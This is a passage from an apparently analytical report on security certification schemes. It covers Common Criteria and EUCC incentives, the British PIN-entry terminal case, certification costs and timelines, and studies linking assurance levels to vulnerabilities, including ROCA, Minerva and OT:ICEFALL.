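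The search is still worth doing. With an honest list of components, it reliably catches known flaws and cheap attacks, according to Patel.

### The argument about who pays

*Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) presents the economic case against such schemes to engineers who work on industrial control systems. It begins with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 100 cars for sale, half worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer $1,500, but owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost all the cars left on the market are bad.

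Buyers of security products have the same problem, and a certificate could solve it by identifying the good products. Anderson and Fuloria argue that this works only if a good vendor can get the certificate more cheaply than a bad one. They mention a 2006 study which found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random sites. Dishonest operators have the most reason to buy a seal if it costs less than cleaning up their sites.

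When laboratories compete for customers, their evaluations can become less reliable evidence of security. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares Common Criteria with the Ware Report of 1970, which led to the Orange Book. Ware wanted evaluators to act for the authority responsible for the system, as the NSA's evaluators did under the Orange Book. Under Common Criteria, vendors have a reason to choose a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The paper reports that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business.

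Anderson and Fuloria describe a case from the late 1990s, when European countries were arguing over standards for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure. The French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then accept the result or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted. The account comes from Anderson's earlier book, so it is one critic's version of events.

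Government evaluation has drawbacks too. Orange Book evaluations, for example, were slow. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories, but they question whether manufacturers should still choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on its work.

### The PIN-entry devices

The critics' main case concerns the terminals on which British shoppers type their PINs. British banks had chosen cards that did not encrypt the data passing between card and terminal. A criminal who tapped that connection could record the PIN and card details, make a magnetic-strip copy of the card, and withdraw cash abroad or from some British machines. Customers therefore depended on the terminal to prevent tapping.

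In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson say they bought two of the most popular models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, on eBay. Neither protected the connection between card and terminal. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the relevant Protection Profile required that tampering with a single terminal should cost at least $25,000. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes the researchers as needing a bent paperclip, a needle and a short length of wire. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back that could hide a tap. Recording and analysing transactions took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design.

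In November 2007 the researchers sent their findings to Visa, the two manufacturers, the banking trade association APACS, and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria in Britain. The BBC broadcast the story the following February. Visa had approved both terminals. APACS had also approved the Ingenico and described it as "Common Criteria evaluated".

The researchers asked who had evaluated the terminals and whether they could see the reports. APACS and Verifone, the maker of the Dione, refused to name the laboratory or release anything. Ingenico and Visa did not reply. GCHQ had no knowledge of the device.

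A licensed laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico terminal, but no official certification body had reviewed the work. Instead, APACS had approved it based on a secret report. For a proper certification, GCHQ would have received the report and published it. GCHQ disclaimed responsibility because APACS had used the word "evaluated" rather than "certified". Murdoch and colleagues note that vendors claimed certification anyway.

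APACS did not withdraw its approval. The banking industry argued that the attacks would not harm cardholders, while Drimer and colleagues cited court cases in which prosecutors accused criminals of using tampered terminals to steal eight-figure sums.

When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks asked courts and adjudicators to treat certification as evidence that the system was secure, but often did not disclose the laboratory's report. Without it, a customer's expert could not find out what the laboratory had tested or which attacks it had missed.

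The case is weaker evidence against Common Criteria than it first appears, because the Ingenico never had an official certificate. Its failure shows what a laboratory can miss when no scheme reviews its work. Anderson and Fuloria say that APACS sponsored the evaluations, so the case is not a simple example of a vendor paying for a lenient test either. The banks saved money by issuing cheaper cards and could often pass the cost of fraud to customers and shops, so they had little reason to want a hostile evaluation. The same incentive problem can arise whenever the organisation that commissions a test does not bear the losses from a bad one, whether or not it is the vendor.

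### Accreditation, oversight and reputation

The designers of Common Criteria knew that laboratories might compete by being lenient, so they included safeguards such as requiring a laboratory to have accreditation and a licence before it can evaluate anything. This should exclude incompetent laboratories but does not guarantee expertise in every kind of product. Anderson and Fuloria say that the promoters of an Icelandic medical database chose a licensed laboratory with little relevant expertise.

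Review by the scheme is a stronger safeguard, because the laboratory cannot issue the certificate itself. This review sometimes changes the outcome, as when a Canadian certifier's questions led a vendor to widen its TOE boundary. Reviewers can also ask for missing evidence or reject a weak argument, but they will find it much harder to notice an attack the evaluator never thought of, because it leaves no gap in the record.

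A scheme can also revoke a laboratory's licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no case of this happening, and three years later Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none. Anderson co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence, and both are now old. Schemes may have avoided revoking licences to protect confidence in their own system, as the tachograph story suggests, or they may have dealt with poor work quietly before it led to a certificate.

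Reputation is probably a weaker check on laboratories than on sellers in most markets. Buyers cannot compare laboratories by their technical reports, because schemes do not publish them. Vendors know more about laboratories, but a reputation for strictness may put them off. A laboratory must keep the scheme's trust, and a vendor may choose a good laboratory to avoid later embarrassment. However, Patel notes that when a certified product turns out to be vulnerable, buyers and the scheme bear much of the damage.

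Exact conformance gives vendors less to gain from looking for a lenient laboratory, because every laboratory has to run the same prescribed tests. The two economic papers do not consider this effect. Laboratories can still be lenient, mostly in the vulnerability analysis and in tests that are difficult to set up.

The critics have shown that the incentive exists and that some evaluations were poor, but not how much of the poor work the incentive explains. To find out, researchers would need to compare flaws in similar products that different laboratories evaluated, and neither paper does this.

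Anderson and Fuloria are more hopeful about industrial control systems. They argue that a plant owner suffers directly when a controller fails, usually understands the equipment, and buys enough of it to insist on proper tests. They recommend giving owners a larger role and advise against imposing Common Criteria on the industry. Fuloria's research was funded by ABB, which makes control systems, and vendors would have had to pay for Common Criteria evaluations. The argument about plant owners is still good, but ISASecure lacks one of the Common Criteria safeguards, because its laboratories grant the certificates themselves and no government body reviews each result.

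### Recognition across borders

Mutual recognition under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) saves vendors a second evaluation, but it lets them choose among national schemes as well as laboratories. A buyer in Canada may rely on a German certifier's supervision of a German laboratory.

The members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4, but since 2014 the limit has been EAL2 for products certified without a collaborative Protection Profile. If Germany certifies the firewall at EAL4 without one, another member has to accept the EAL2 part of the work but can ignore the source code review and the harder vulnerability analysis. Those parts depend most on the evaluator's judgement, so accepting them requires the most trust in another country's supervision.

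European countries had a separate agreement under the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). The EU replaced it with the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), established by Regulation 2024/482. EUCC builds on the SOG-IS agreement, including its procedures and documents, according to the regulation's first recital (in the copy on the legal site Lexaris). According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, the scheme went live on 27 February 2025, with a transition period ending in January 2026. The French agency ANSSI issued the first two certificates six weeks after the launch, including one for a Thales tachograph smart card.

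EUCC has two assurance levels, which Article 4 of the regulation, in Glama's copy, ties to the vulnerability analysis:

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | EALs that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |

"High" therefore covers a very wide range of attackers, so a smart card buyer should ask for the component as well as the level.

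The regulation provides for peer assessment, in which certifiers from other member states examine a body that issues "high" certificates. It also makes national authorities responsible for monitoring certifiers, laboratories and certificate holders. Under these measures, a government is no longer the only judge of the bodies it has approved, a weakness that the tachograph case exposed.

EUCC has also opened certification to private companies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that a private body in Spain has issued a certificate at the "substantial" level. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* states that the company's certification body can issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4 and has formally approved two atsec laboratories, in Sweden and Germany. If the certification body reviews evaluations from those laboratories, the tester and the reviewer will belong to the same corporate group. They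 may still work independently, but they are less separate than a government agency and a private company it reviews.

Accreditation under EUCC is not yet uniform. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, organised a workshop with ENISA in April 2026 because its members still needed to harmonise how they accredit laboratories and define what each one may test. ENISA was updating the accreditation requirements at the same time.

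### Who requires a certificate

In the United States, demand for certification comes from procurement. The certification rule for national security systems is based on a national policy, CNSSP 11. Other buyers can ask for the same certificate, but the policy does not require them to.

EU certification is generally voluntary. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would keep it that way, while making certificates more useful for showing compliance with other EU laws. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that the proposal would allow 12 months by default to develop a new scheme. Companies could certify their overall cybersecurity posture as well as products, services and processes.

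The Cyber Resilience Act has a wider reach because it sets legal requirements for almost any connected product on the EU market. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* lists firewalls and industrial controllers with remote monitoring among the products covered. The act entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' reporting obligations started on 11 September 2026, according to the Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). These obligations include notifying ENISA within 24 hours about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

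A certificate could help a manufacturer show that its product complies. The European Commission planned a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, for the last quarter of 2026 to specify when an EUCC certificate creates a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities would treat the product as compliant unless they had evidence to the contrary. At an earlier meeting with stakeholders, the Commission was still working out the conditions. ENISA has invited companies to take part in pilot evaluations.

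The act and a Security Target can define the product differently. If the firewall needs the vendor's cloud console to perform one of its functions, the act treats the console as part of the product, but the vendor may have left it outside the TOE boundary. The EUCC certificate would then cover only part of what the law covers, and the vendor would need other evidence for the console.

Under Article 27, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a product that conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is also presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. IEC 62443 could become important for industrial suppliers in this way, because a European standard derived from it could create the presumption once the Commission had listed it. A certificate against IEC 62443 does not create the presumption by itself.

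Most of these standards are unfinished. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the first standard's publication date as 18 November 2026 and puts the number in preparation at more than 30. The first standard sets out general principles for a product's whole life, from design to decommissioning. Later standards are to set the detailed requirements for particular products that a supplier of controllers would need.

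## What certification costs and how long it takes

A vendor that needs a certificate to reach a market has to work out whether the extra sales will cover the cost. The laboratory's fee is only part of that cost, and many published figures leave out the rest.

### What the vendor pays for

| Cost | What it covers | Effect of a higher EAL |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory fee | the evaluators' time | rises, because evaluators check more evidence and, from EAL4, consider stronger attackers |
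| Documentation | the Security Target, design descriptions and test records | rises, largely because of the design evidence |
| Consultants | help with the documents and the scope | probably rises with the documentation |
| Engineering changes | missing features and flaws that evaluators find | depends on the product up to EAL4, but can jump at EAL5 if old code needs restructuring |
| Delay | sales lost while the vendor waits | rises with the length of the evaluation |
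| Re-evaluation | repeating work for a new version | rises, because there is more work to repeat |

*Information Assurance* (2006), a study of the American scheme by GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that the vendor and the laboratory negotiate the fee, and that the evaluation's scope and the product's design also affect the cost. GAO found that vendors tended to include features in the Security Target that agencies might not need, and paid to have them evaluated. A vendor may therefore draw a narrow TOE boundary to save money as well as to avoid scrutiny. Design matters because the evaluators may be able to skip much of the firewall's other code if a few modules perform all its security functions, but not if those functions are scattered through the whole product.

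Vendors new to the process are often surprised by the documentation it requires. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to complete the required documents before testing could begin. A vendor that keeps its documents up to date can finish its next evaluation faster and more cheaply.

Delay costs the vendor sales and leaves the buyer with old products. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the official list were not the most current versions. Daniel Kent of Cisco said in FCW's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the study, that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. One vendor that GAO visited had started its evaluation before releasing the product. Bartsch claims in slides hosted by ENISA that an evaluation run alongside development takes only about a month longer than development alone.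 That is probably realistic only for a vendor that planned for certification from the start.

### Why rework is hard to budget for

A vendor can get a quote for the laboratory's planned work, but nobody can predict how much of it will need to be redone. According to Patel, the cost of a mistake depends heavily on when someone notices it.

Suppose the firewall's Security Target lists an encryption option that the firewall does not offer, because the vendor copied the text from an earlier product. The vendor can just delete the line if it notices the error before signing a contract, but if the evaluator finds it halfway through testing, work on the affected requirements stops, the vendor amends the Security Target, and the scheme has to review it again.

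Adding the missing option may cost more, because the laboratory has to wait for new firmware. The new build can also invalidate weeks of evidence from tests on the earlier build, which the vendor no longer intends to certify. Moving the TOE boundary late is among the most expensive corrections, because the test plans and design evidence all depend on that boundary.

Patel says that problems with evidence slow an evaluation down, as documents go back and forth between the vendor and the laboratory, but rarely cause it to fail. He advises vendors to compare their product with the exact version of a Protection Profile before choosing that profile, and to run the laboratory's checks themselves before the laboratory does. Exact conformance makes those checks easier to run in advance, because the profile's tests are public.

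GAO notes that if evaluators found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove the feature from the evaluation, which was cheaper than fixing it. A vendor that has overspent has a reason to do this, and the customer might never learn why the feature is missing from the Security Target. A profile that requires the feature would prevent the vendor from removing it.

Some delays are outside the vendor's control. GAO reported that NIAP was losing qualified validators, who review the laboratories' work, and warned that this could delay certificates. At that time, 142 products were in evaluation.

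### Where the familiar figures come from

Estimates that have circulated for more than twenty years put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. They go back at least to 27 October 2004, when Yasin (2004), in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*, reported a conference talk by Jean Schaffer, then the director of NIAP. Schaffer got the figures from the laboratories. She was answering critics who said evaluations cost too much and took too long, and she argued that time and cost depended more on the commercial market than on the process.

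The ranges were soon repeated without their context. Young's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives both in the present tense, without a source or a date.

The GAO study is probably not the source of Schaffer's figures. It also covers cost and time at EAL2 to EAL4, but it came out 17 months after her talk and its numbers differ. The cost scale on its chart ends at $350,000, less than half of her upper figure for EAL4, though the time scale runs to 25 months, which is compatible with hers. GAO got its data from laboratories and called its costs a sample, so the two sets of figures may describe different evaluations.

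Other figures from the period are similar. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) reports two years and $250,000 for a typical evaluation, a figure that his source, a commentator named Smith, took from earlier studies. DLT's *Uncommon Criteria* (2011), a company blog post, says that laboratory fees alone can easily exceed $250,000 and that a certificate takes one to two years. These accounts may share sources, so they may not independently confirm each other.

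These figures are out of date, because prices have risen since 2004 and the American scheme no longer evaluates products at EAL2 or EAL4. Schaffer gave the cost of testing, which probably excludes the vendor's own documentation and engineering.

Durations are also hard to compare because vendors and laboratories measure different periods. GAO found that vendors count from when they decide to seek a certificate until they receive it, while laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Suppose the firewall vendor decides in early January, spends six months on documents, and signs a contract at the start of July. The laboratory finishes testing at the end of November, and the scheme issues the certificate at the end of January. The vendor would count 13 months and the laboratory five.

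### Newer estimates

Recent figures come mostly from companies that sell evaluations. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+*, a laboratory's advertisement, says that an EAL4+ evaluation is possible within four months. This could be consistent with the older figure of one to two years, because the advertisement gives a possible duration rather than a usual one and may exclude preparation and the scheme's review. QIMA's *FAQs*, from a testing company, gives "several months" as typical, depending on the product's complexity, the assurance claimed and the completeness of the documents. Corsec's *Deconstructing Common Criteria* calls it a myth that cost is a primary barrier, but Corsec is a consultancy that makes its money from vendors who pursue certification.

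Academic papers are more independent but not much more precise. Janovsky and colleagues put the time at months or even years and the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but they cite older publications and did not collect prices themselves. Patel (2026) gives much the same range, also from earlier research.

Cost is still a concern within the schemes. The agenda of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC, 2025) lists a talk by Nurul Asha Binti Jeffridin of CyberSecurity Malaysia on the "escalating cost" of compliance in a "fragmented certification landscape". The agenda gives no figures, but the title suggests that differences between national schemes are part of the problem. Another talk, by a laboratory manager, was about combining an EUCC evaluation with one against NIAP's profiles. A vendor that sells in Europe and the United States may need both evaluations.

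None of these figures covers IEC 62443, but the structure of ISASecure's certificates gives some idea of its costs. One process audit can cover many products, so it costs less per product for a large manufacturer than for a company that makes only one controller. Most of the extra expense at SL 4 is probably the engineering work the supplier must do to build the additional functions. The supplier also pays for its own penetration tests, which would not appear on the laboratory's invoice.

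### Who stays out of the market

A certificate costs about the same whether the vendor sells a hundred units or a hundred million. According to Bartsch's slides, more than 200 billion certified items were made over twenty years under more than 3,000 certificates, and certification cost far less than one euro per item. On those figures, each certificate covers roughly 67 million items on average, a volume that only products such as chips and smart cards reach.

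If an evaluation costs $150,000, a company that makes ten million smart cards pays 1.5 cents per card. A small company that expects to sell 500 firewalls pays $300 per firewall, or $3,000 if it sells only 50. The small company also has to find the money before it knows whether it will win a contract.

Established vendors also have documents they can reuse and staff who know the process, and they are more likely to have a customer waiting. DLT told vendors that they needed to work with a prospective buyer, who would act as a sponsor, to settle the Security Target and the assurance level. A new company may therefore need a government customer before it can get the certificate required to win one.

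Smith says in Jackson's article that if a company does not find the process cost-effective, it does not have its product evaluated, and nobody benefits. In GAO's survey, seven of the 18 agencies said that products they needed were not on the list of evaluated products, and agencies also found the choice limited compared with the general market. American policy let agencies defer compliance case by case if no evaluated product met their needs. This reduced the harm from missing products but also weakened the incentive to certify.

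The records omit companies that never apply, so it is hard to know how many vendors the cost keeps out. The American list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. Many vendors evidently thought the expense worthwhile, though those selling for national security systems had little choice after July 2002, when a rule requiring those systems to use evaluated products took effect.

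Even some supporters of evaluation doubted its value for money. Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation was no worse than any other inspection process but was not cost-effective. A presentation at ACSAC, a computer security conference, argued more narrowly that evaluations cost too much for low-assurance products. A small vendor at EAL2 pays for a lot of documentation and gets a certificate that covers resistance only to weak attackers.

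### Fixed-time evaluation

France and Germany responded with schemes that set a time limit for evaluations in advance. According to a joint publication by the two national agencies (ANSSI and BSI, 2022), the first was France's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (CSPN, "first-level security certification"), which began a little more than ten years before the publication. Germany followed in 2021 with the *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung* (BSZ, "accelerated security certification"). The two schemes share a methodology, and since 2022 each country has recognised the other's certificates. The European standard EN 17640 sets out a general fixed-time method that other schemes can adopt.

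To make it easier for manufacturers to enter certification, the agencies reduced the preparation required and focused testing on the parts of the product that matter most to its security claims. Vendors therefore write less documentation, and they can budget for the laboratory's work because they know at the start how many days it will take.

Fixing the time changes what the evaluators can conclude. A Common Criteria evaluation takes longer for a complicated product because the evaluators must complete all the work listed in the methodology. In a fixed-time evaluation, they examine a complicated product less deeply unless the scheme allows more days for it. Suppose the scheme allots 30 working days to the firewall. The evaluators spend 10 days on installation, reading and the report, and divide the other 20 equally among five security functions, so each function gets four days. They would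 probably miss a flaw that takes an expert three weeks to find and exploit.

Under a fixed-time scheme, the certifier can state that competent evaluators found no way to defeat the product's claimed protections within a set time. This is weaker than the claim behind AVA_VAN.3, for example, that no attack scoring 13 points or less succeeds. In practice the gap is narrower because Common Criteria laboratories also work to a schedule, and under a fixed-time scheme the buyer at least knows what the limit was.

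The cap also changes who suffers from poor preparation. If the firewall's manual is wrong and the evaluators lose three days getting the product to work, a Common Criteria evaluation runs late and the vendor pays for the delay. Under a strict cap, the evaluators have three fewer days for testing, and the buyer gets less assurance from the same certificate. A scheme could prevent this by rejecting products that are not ready, or by pausing the time limit until the vendor corrects the manual.

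Less paperwork also means less evidence about the vendor's process, such as who can change the source code. This may be acceptable for a small vendor whose customers mainly fear ordinary attackers, since the alternative is often no independent test at all. It would be a poor fit for smart cards, because attackers may spend months on one design and use what they learn against millions of copies.

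## Whether certified products have fewer or milder vulnerabilities

A vendor can spend a year and several hundred thousand dollars on a certificate. Researchers can look for evidence that this makes products more secure by comparing the Common Criteria schemes' public lists of certified products with government databases of known vulnerabilities. The main study of this kind found that products with more rigorous evaluations have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The evidence for IEC 62443 is much thinner.

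### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues built their sec-certs program partly to answer this question and published a journal version of the study in 2024. The program collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website, then searched for each product in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST maintains.

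The two sources name products differently. A certificate might be for "Acme Secure Gateway 5.1.2", while the database lists "acme gateway 5.1". The program accepts a match only if the vendor is identical, the version numbers agree and the names are similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of them were correct.

That figure shows that most of the matches are right, but the program may still have missed many vulnerabilities. It found a product entry in the database for only 684 certificates, or 13%, and the team treats its counts as a lower bound.

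The researchers left smart cards out of the statistics because that industry does not rely on the database to report flaws. This is a large omission, since smart cards and their chips are the main products with high assurance levels. Among all the certified smart cards, the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities, ROCA and Titan, both described below.

About 7% of the certificates in the collection (362) had at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate. This share doesn't measure how often evaluations fail, because products stay in use for years after certification and most disclosures would come late even if the laboratory had found nearly everything. The other 41% were public before certification, but the evaluation did not necessarily miss them, because the vendor may have patched the evaluated version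 or the flaw may lie outside the TOE.

The most common flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, followed by failures to check input and leaks of sensitive information. Other researchers found a similar mix in open-source software. Evaluation therefore does not seem to eliminate any common type of flaw, although certified products could still have fewer flaws overall.

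### Assurance level, number and severity

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products with higher assurance requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to +1 (the same order). They measured severity by the average base score of a product's vulnerabilities under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

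| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Configuration management scope (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management capabilities (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
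| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The EAL has no significant link with the number of vulnerabilities, but products with higher EALs tend to have less severe ones. The team calls the severity correlations of −0.28 and −0.35 strong, which overstates them. Squaring each coefficient gives the share of the variation in severity rankings that the EAL accounts for, which is only about 8% and 12%.

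Configuration management (control over versions) and vulnerability analysis (attack testing) have the strongest links with severity. The study cannot show whether configuration management matters as much as vulnerability analysis, because the components rise together in an EAL package. A product with strict configuration management usually also had a harder vulnerability analysis, and the researchers did not separate the two.

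The result for severity is also based on far fewer products than the collection contains, because a product with no recorded vulnerabilities has no average severity. The coefficient and p-value for the EAL imply a sample of about 200 products.

The vulnerability count for the EAL covers 2,927 certificates, but at least three-quarters have no matching entry in the database and therefore count as having zero vulnerabilities. Some of those products may be very secure, while others may be obscure or have names the program failed to match. With so many uninformative zeros, a real effect of evaluation on the number of flaws would be hard to see.

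### Other explanations for the correlations

Vendors choose their assurance level, so a vendor that already writes careful code may choose a high level because it expects to pass. Its products would have milder vulnerabilities even if the evaluation changed nothing.

Product type could have a similar effect. The scoring system gives a flaw a higher score if an attacker can exploit it over a network without logging in. Firewalls and routers are constantly exposed to networks, so their flaws will often score high. If most of them have modest assurance requirements, as they do under the American profiles, and less exposed products have higher ones, then product type alone will make severity fall as assurance rises. The correlations were not adjusted for product category.

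The certification date also matters, because the American scheme moved from EAL4 to profiles with lighter assurance requirements while researchers were publishing more vulnerabilities every year. Old and new certificates therefore differ both in the assurance they required and in how many vulnerabilities were being published when they were issued.

The figures for flaw remediation show how reporting habits can affect vulnerability counts. The researchers tested only for negative correlations and report finding no positive ones. However, their p-value for flaw remediation and the number of vulnerabilities is 0.994, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.006, below their threshold of 0.01. Products whose vendors had an evaluated procedure for handling flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. The procedure probably didn't cause them. A vendor that accepts reports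 and publishes advisories creates database entries that wouldn't exist if it ignored reports or fixed flaws quietly.

The program also counts a vulnerability in any part of a product, because it cannot read the TOE boundary. Janovsky and colleagues mention a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. A flaw in that interface would still count against the certified product, even if no evaluator had looked for it. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that users expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

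The most important limit is that the study includes only certified products. The researchers can compare EAL2 with EAL4, but they have no uncertified firewalls to compare with the certified ones. Their data therefore can't show whether a certified product is safer than an uncertified one, which is the question a buyer is most likely to ask.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

The best-known failures are in the smart card and security chip sector, which the statistics leave out. ROCA, made public in October 2017, was a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied with its certified security chips. Some of the sec-certs researchers helped discover it.

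Infineon's library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. The primes the library chose had a recognisable structure, so for some common key lengths an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key without physical access to the card.

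Estonia was badly exposed, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. An Austrian provider had sent a warning to all EU member states on 20 June 2017, but according to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government could not tell from it that its own cards were affected. The warning named two card platforms and the company that integrated them, but not Infineon. The government did not receive the information it needed until early September, shortly before municipal elections. In November it suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 cards until their holders updated them.

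The public certificates could have helped, but not easily. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the two products in the memo to two certified Infineon chips, and then to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different chip with the same library. An expert would have had to recognise that the products shared the library and search for its version number. The first entry in the vulnerability database was also of little help to card users, because it described the flaw as affecting the security chips in computers and listed mostly laptops.

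### Keys that leak during signing

The other well-known cases concern ECDSA, a digital signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The device needs a fresh secret number for each signature. If its signing time or electromagnetic radiation reveals a little about that number, an attacker who collects enough signatures can calculate the private key.

TPM-Fail (2019) was a timing attack on several makes of trusted platform module, the chip that protects keys in many computers. One of the vulnerable modules, from STMicroelectronics, had a Common Criteria certificate. The discoverers reported one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues later matched the vulnerable firmware versions to six certificates.

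Minerva, from the same year, exploited similar leakage in a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect. The card used a separately certified cryptographic library from Atmel, whose Security Target described a "secure" set of elliptic curve functions, protected against attackers who measure a chip's power use, and a "fast" set without that protection. The leak probably occurred because the card's developers called the fast functions by mistake. The finished card leaked its key even though the library's certificate was accurate and its documentation contained the information developers needed.

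In 2021 researchers extracted keys from the NXP chip in Google's Titan security key by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that does the same to an Infineon library used in YubiKey login devices. Roche says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Both attacks require laboratory equipment and physical access to the device, so they endanger most users much less than ROCA did.

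### Why high-level evaluations missed them

Nobody outside the schemes can say exactly what went wrong, because the laboratories' technical reports are confidential. The published material suggests several explanations.

A card with the ROCA flaw would create valid signatures and pass any test that compared its output with the correct result. The weakness showed up only in the statistics of many keys, or in a mathematical analysis of how the library chose its primes. Evaluators judge how a vendor has implemented an algorithm but not the algorithm itself. The flawed method of generating primes could count as either, so an evaluator may have assumed that somebody else had judged it.

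Minerva points to a problem with products built from certified parts. The laboratory that evaluates a card relies on the earlier evaluation of the chip and its library, because repeating that work would be expensive. It still has to check that the developers used the library safely, and it can easily miss a mistake if the only sign is a tiny difference in timing.

Reusing results can also spread an oversight. If the first laboratory misses a leak in a library, every later evaluation that relies on its verdict will probably miss it too. Eighty such evaluations are therefore much weaker evidence that the library is secure than 80 independent attempts to break it.

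The attackers also had advantages. Academic researchers can spend months on one chip and invent new techniques, while a laboratory mostly applies known ones within a schedule. The AVA_VAN thresholds also allow a product to pass when some attacks succeed, provided those attacks are hard enough. An attack that needs the device and expensive equipment might qualify, depending on how a scheme scored it, but ROCA would not, because it worked remotely on public keys.

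The four or five famous cases show that products certified at the highest levels can still have serious flaws, and that a flaw in a shared component can affect over a hundred certificates at once. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers study the products they find most interesting and rarely publish papers about certified chips that withstood months of attack.

### Industrial products that were insecure by design

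For IEC 62443, the evidence comes mainly from OT:ICEFALL, a project by the security company Forescout. OT stands for operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial processes. The project's first report covered 56 vulnerabilities, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued advisories to accompany it (CISA, 2022). By June 2023 the total had reached 61.

In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 product families from ten large vendors. They chose products common among Forescout's customers, recorded the traffic between each device and its control software, and reverse-engineered the software. A second person checked each finding.

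Every product family had at least one vulnerability that the researchers considered trivial. About half of the devices accepted new firmware without authentication, and 78% did not use cryptographic signatures to check that the firmware was genuine. If the treatment works used such a device, an intruder on the control network could replace the software that doses the chlorine. None of the examined systems checked a signature on the control program either.

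Vendors disputed some of the findings. The researchers accepted the vendor's view in fewer than five cases and could not reach agreement on more than ten issues, most of them with two vendors. Some vendors did not consider an insecure option a vulnerability if they had kept it for compatibility with old equipment. Ron Fabela of the security company SynSaber, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*, asked whether it helps to record engineering decisions as vulnerabilities, since plant owners mostly cannot patch them.

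### Which certificates the products held

Forescout reported that 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification. This figure is limited evidence against IEC 62443 because it combines four kinds of certificate. Only two of them, ISASecure's component certificate (including its older version for embedded devices) and its system certificate, are based on the standard.

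The third is GE's Achilles Communications Certification, which Wetzels and colleagues describe as similar to part 4-2 but not based on it. The fourth is CSPN, the French fixed-time scheme.

The 2023 paper does not break the 74% down. Slavin, in *A Summary of Forescout's OT*, a blog post for an email security company, gives these shares:

| Certificate | Based on IEC 62443 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ISASecure component | yes | 12% |
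| ISASecure system | yes | 6% |
| GE Achilles Communications | no | 44% |
| CSPN | no | 3% |
| None | – | 26% |

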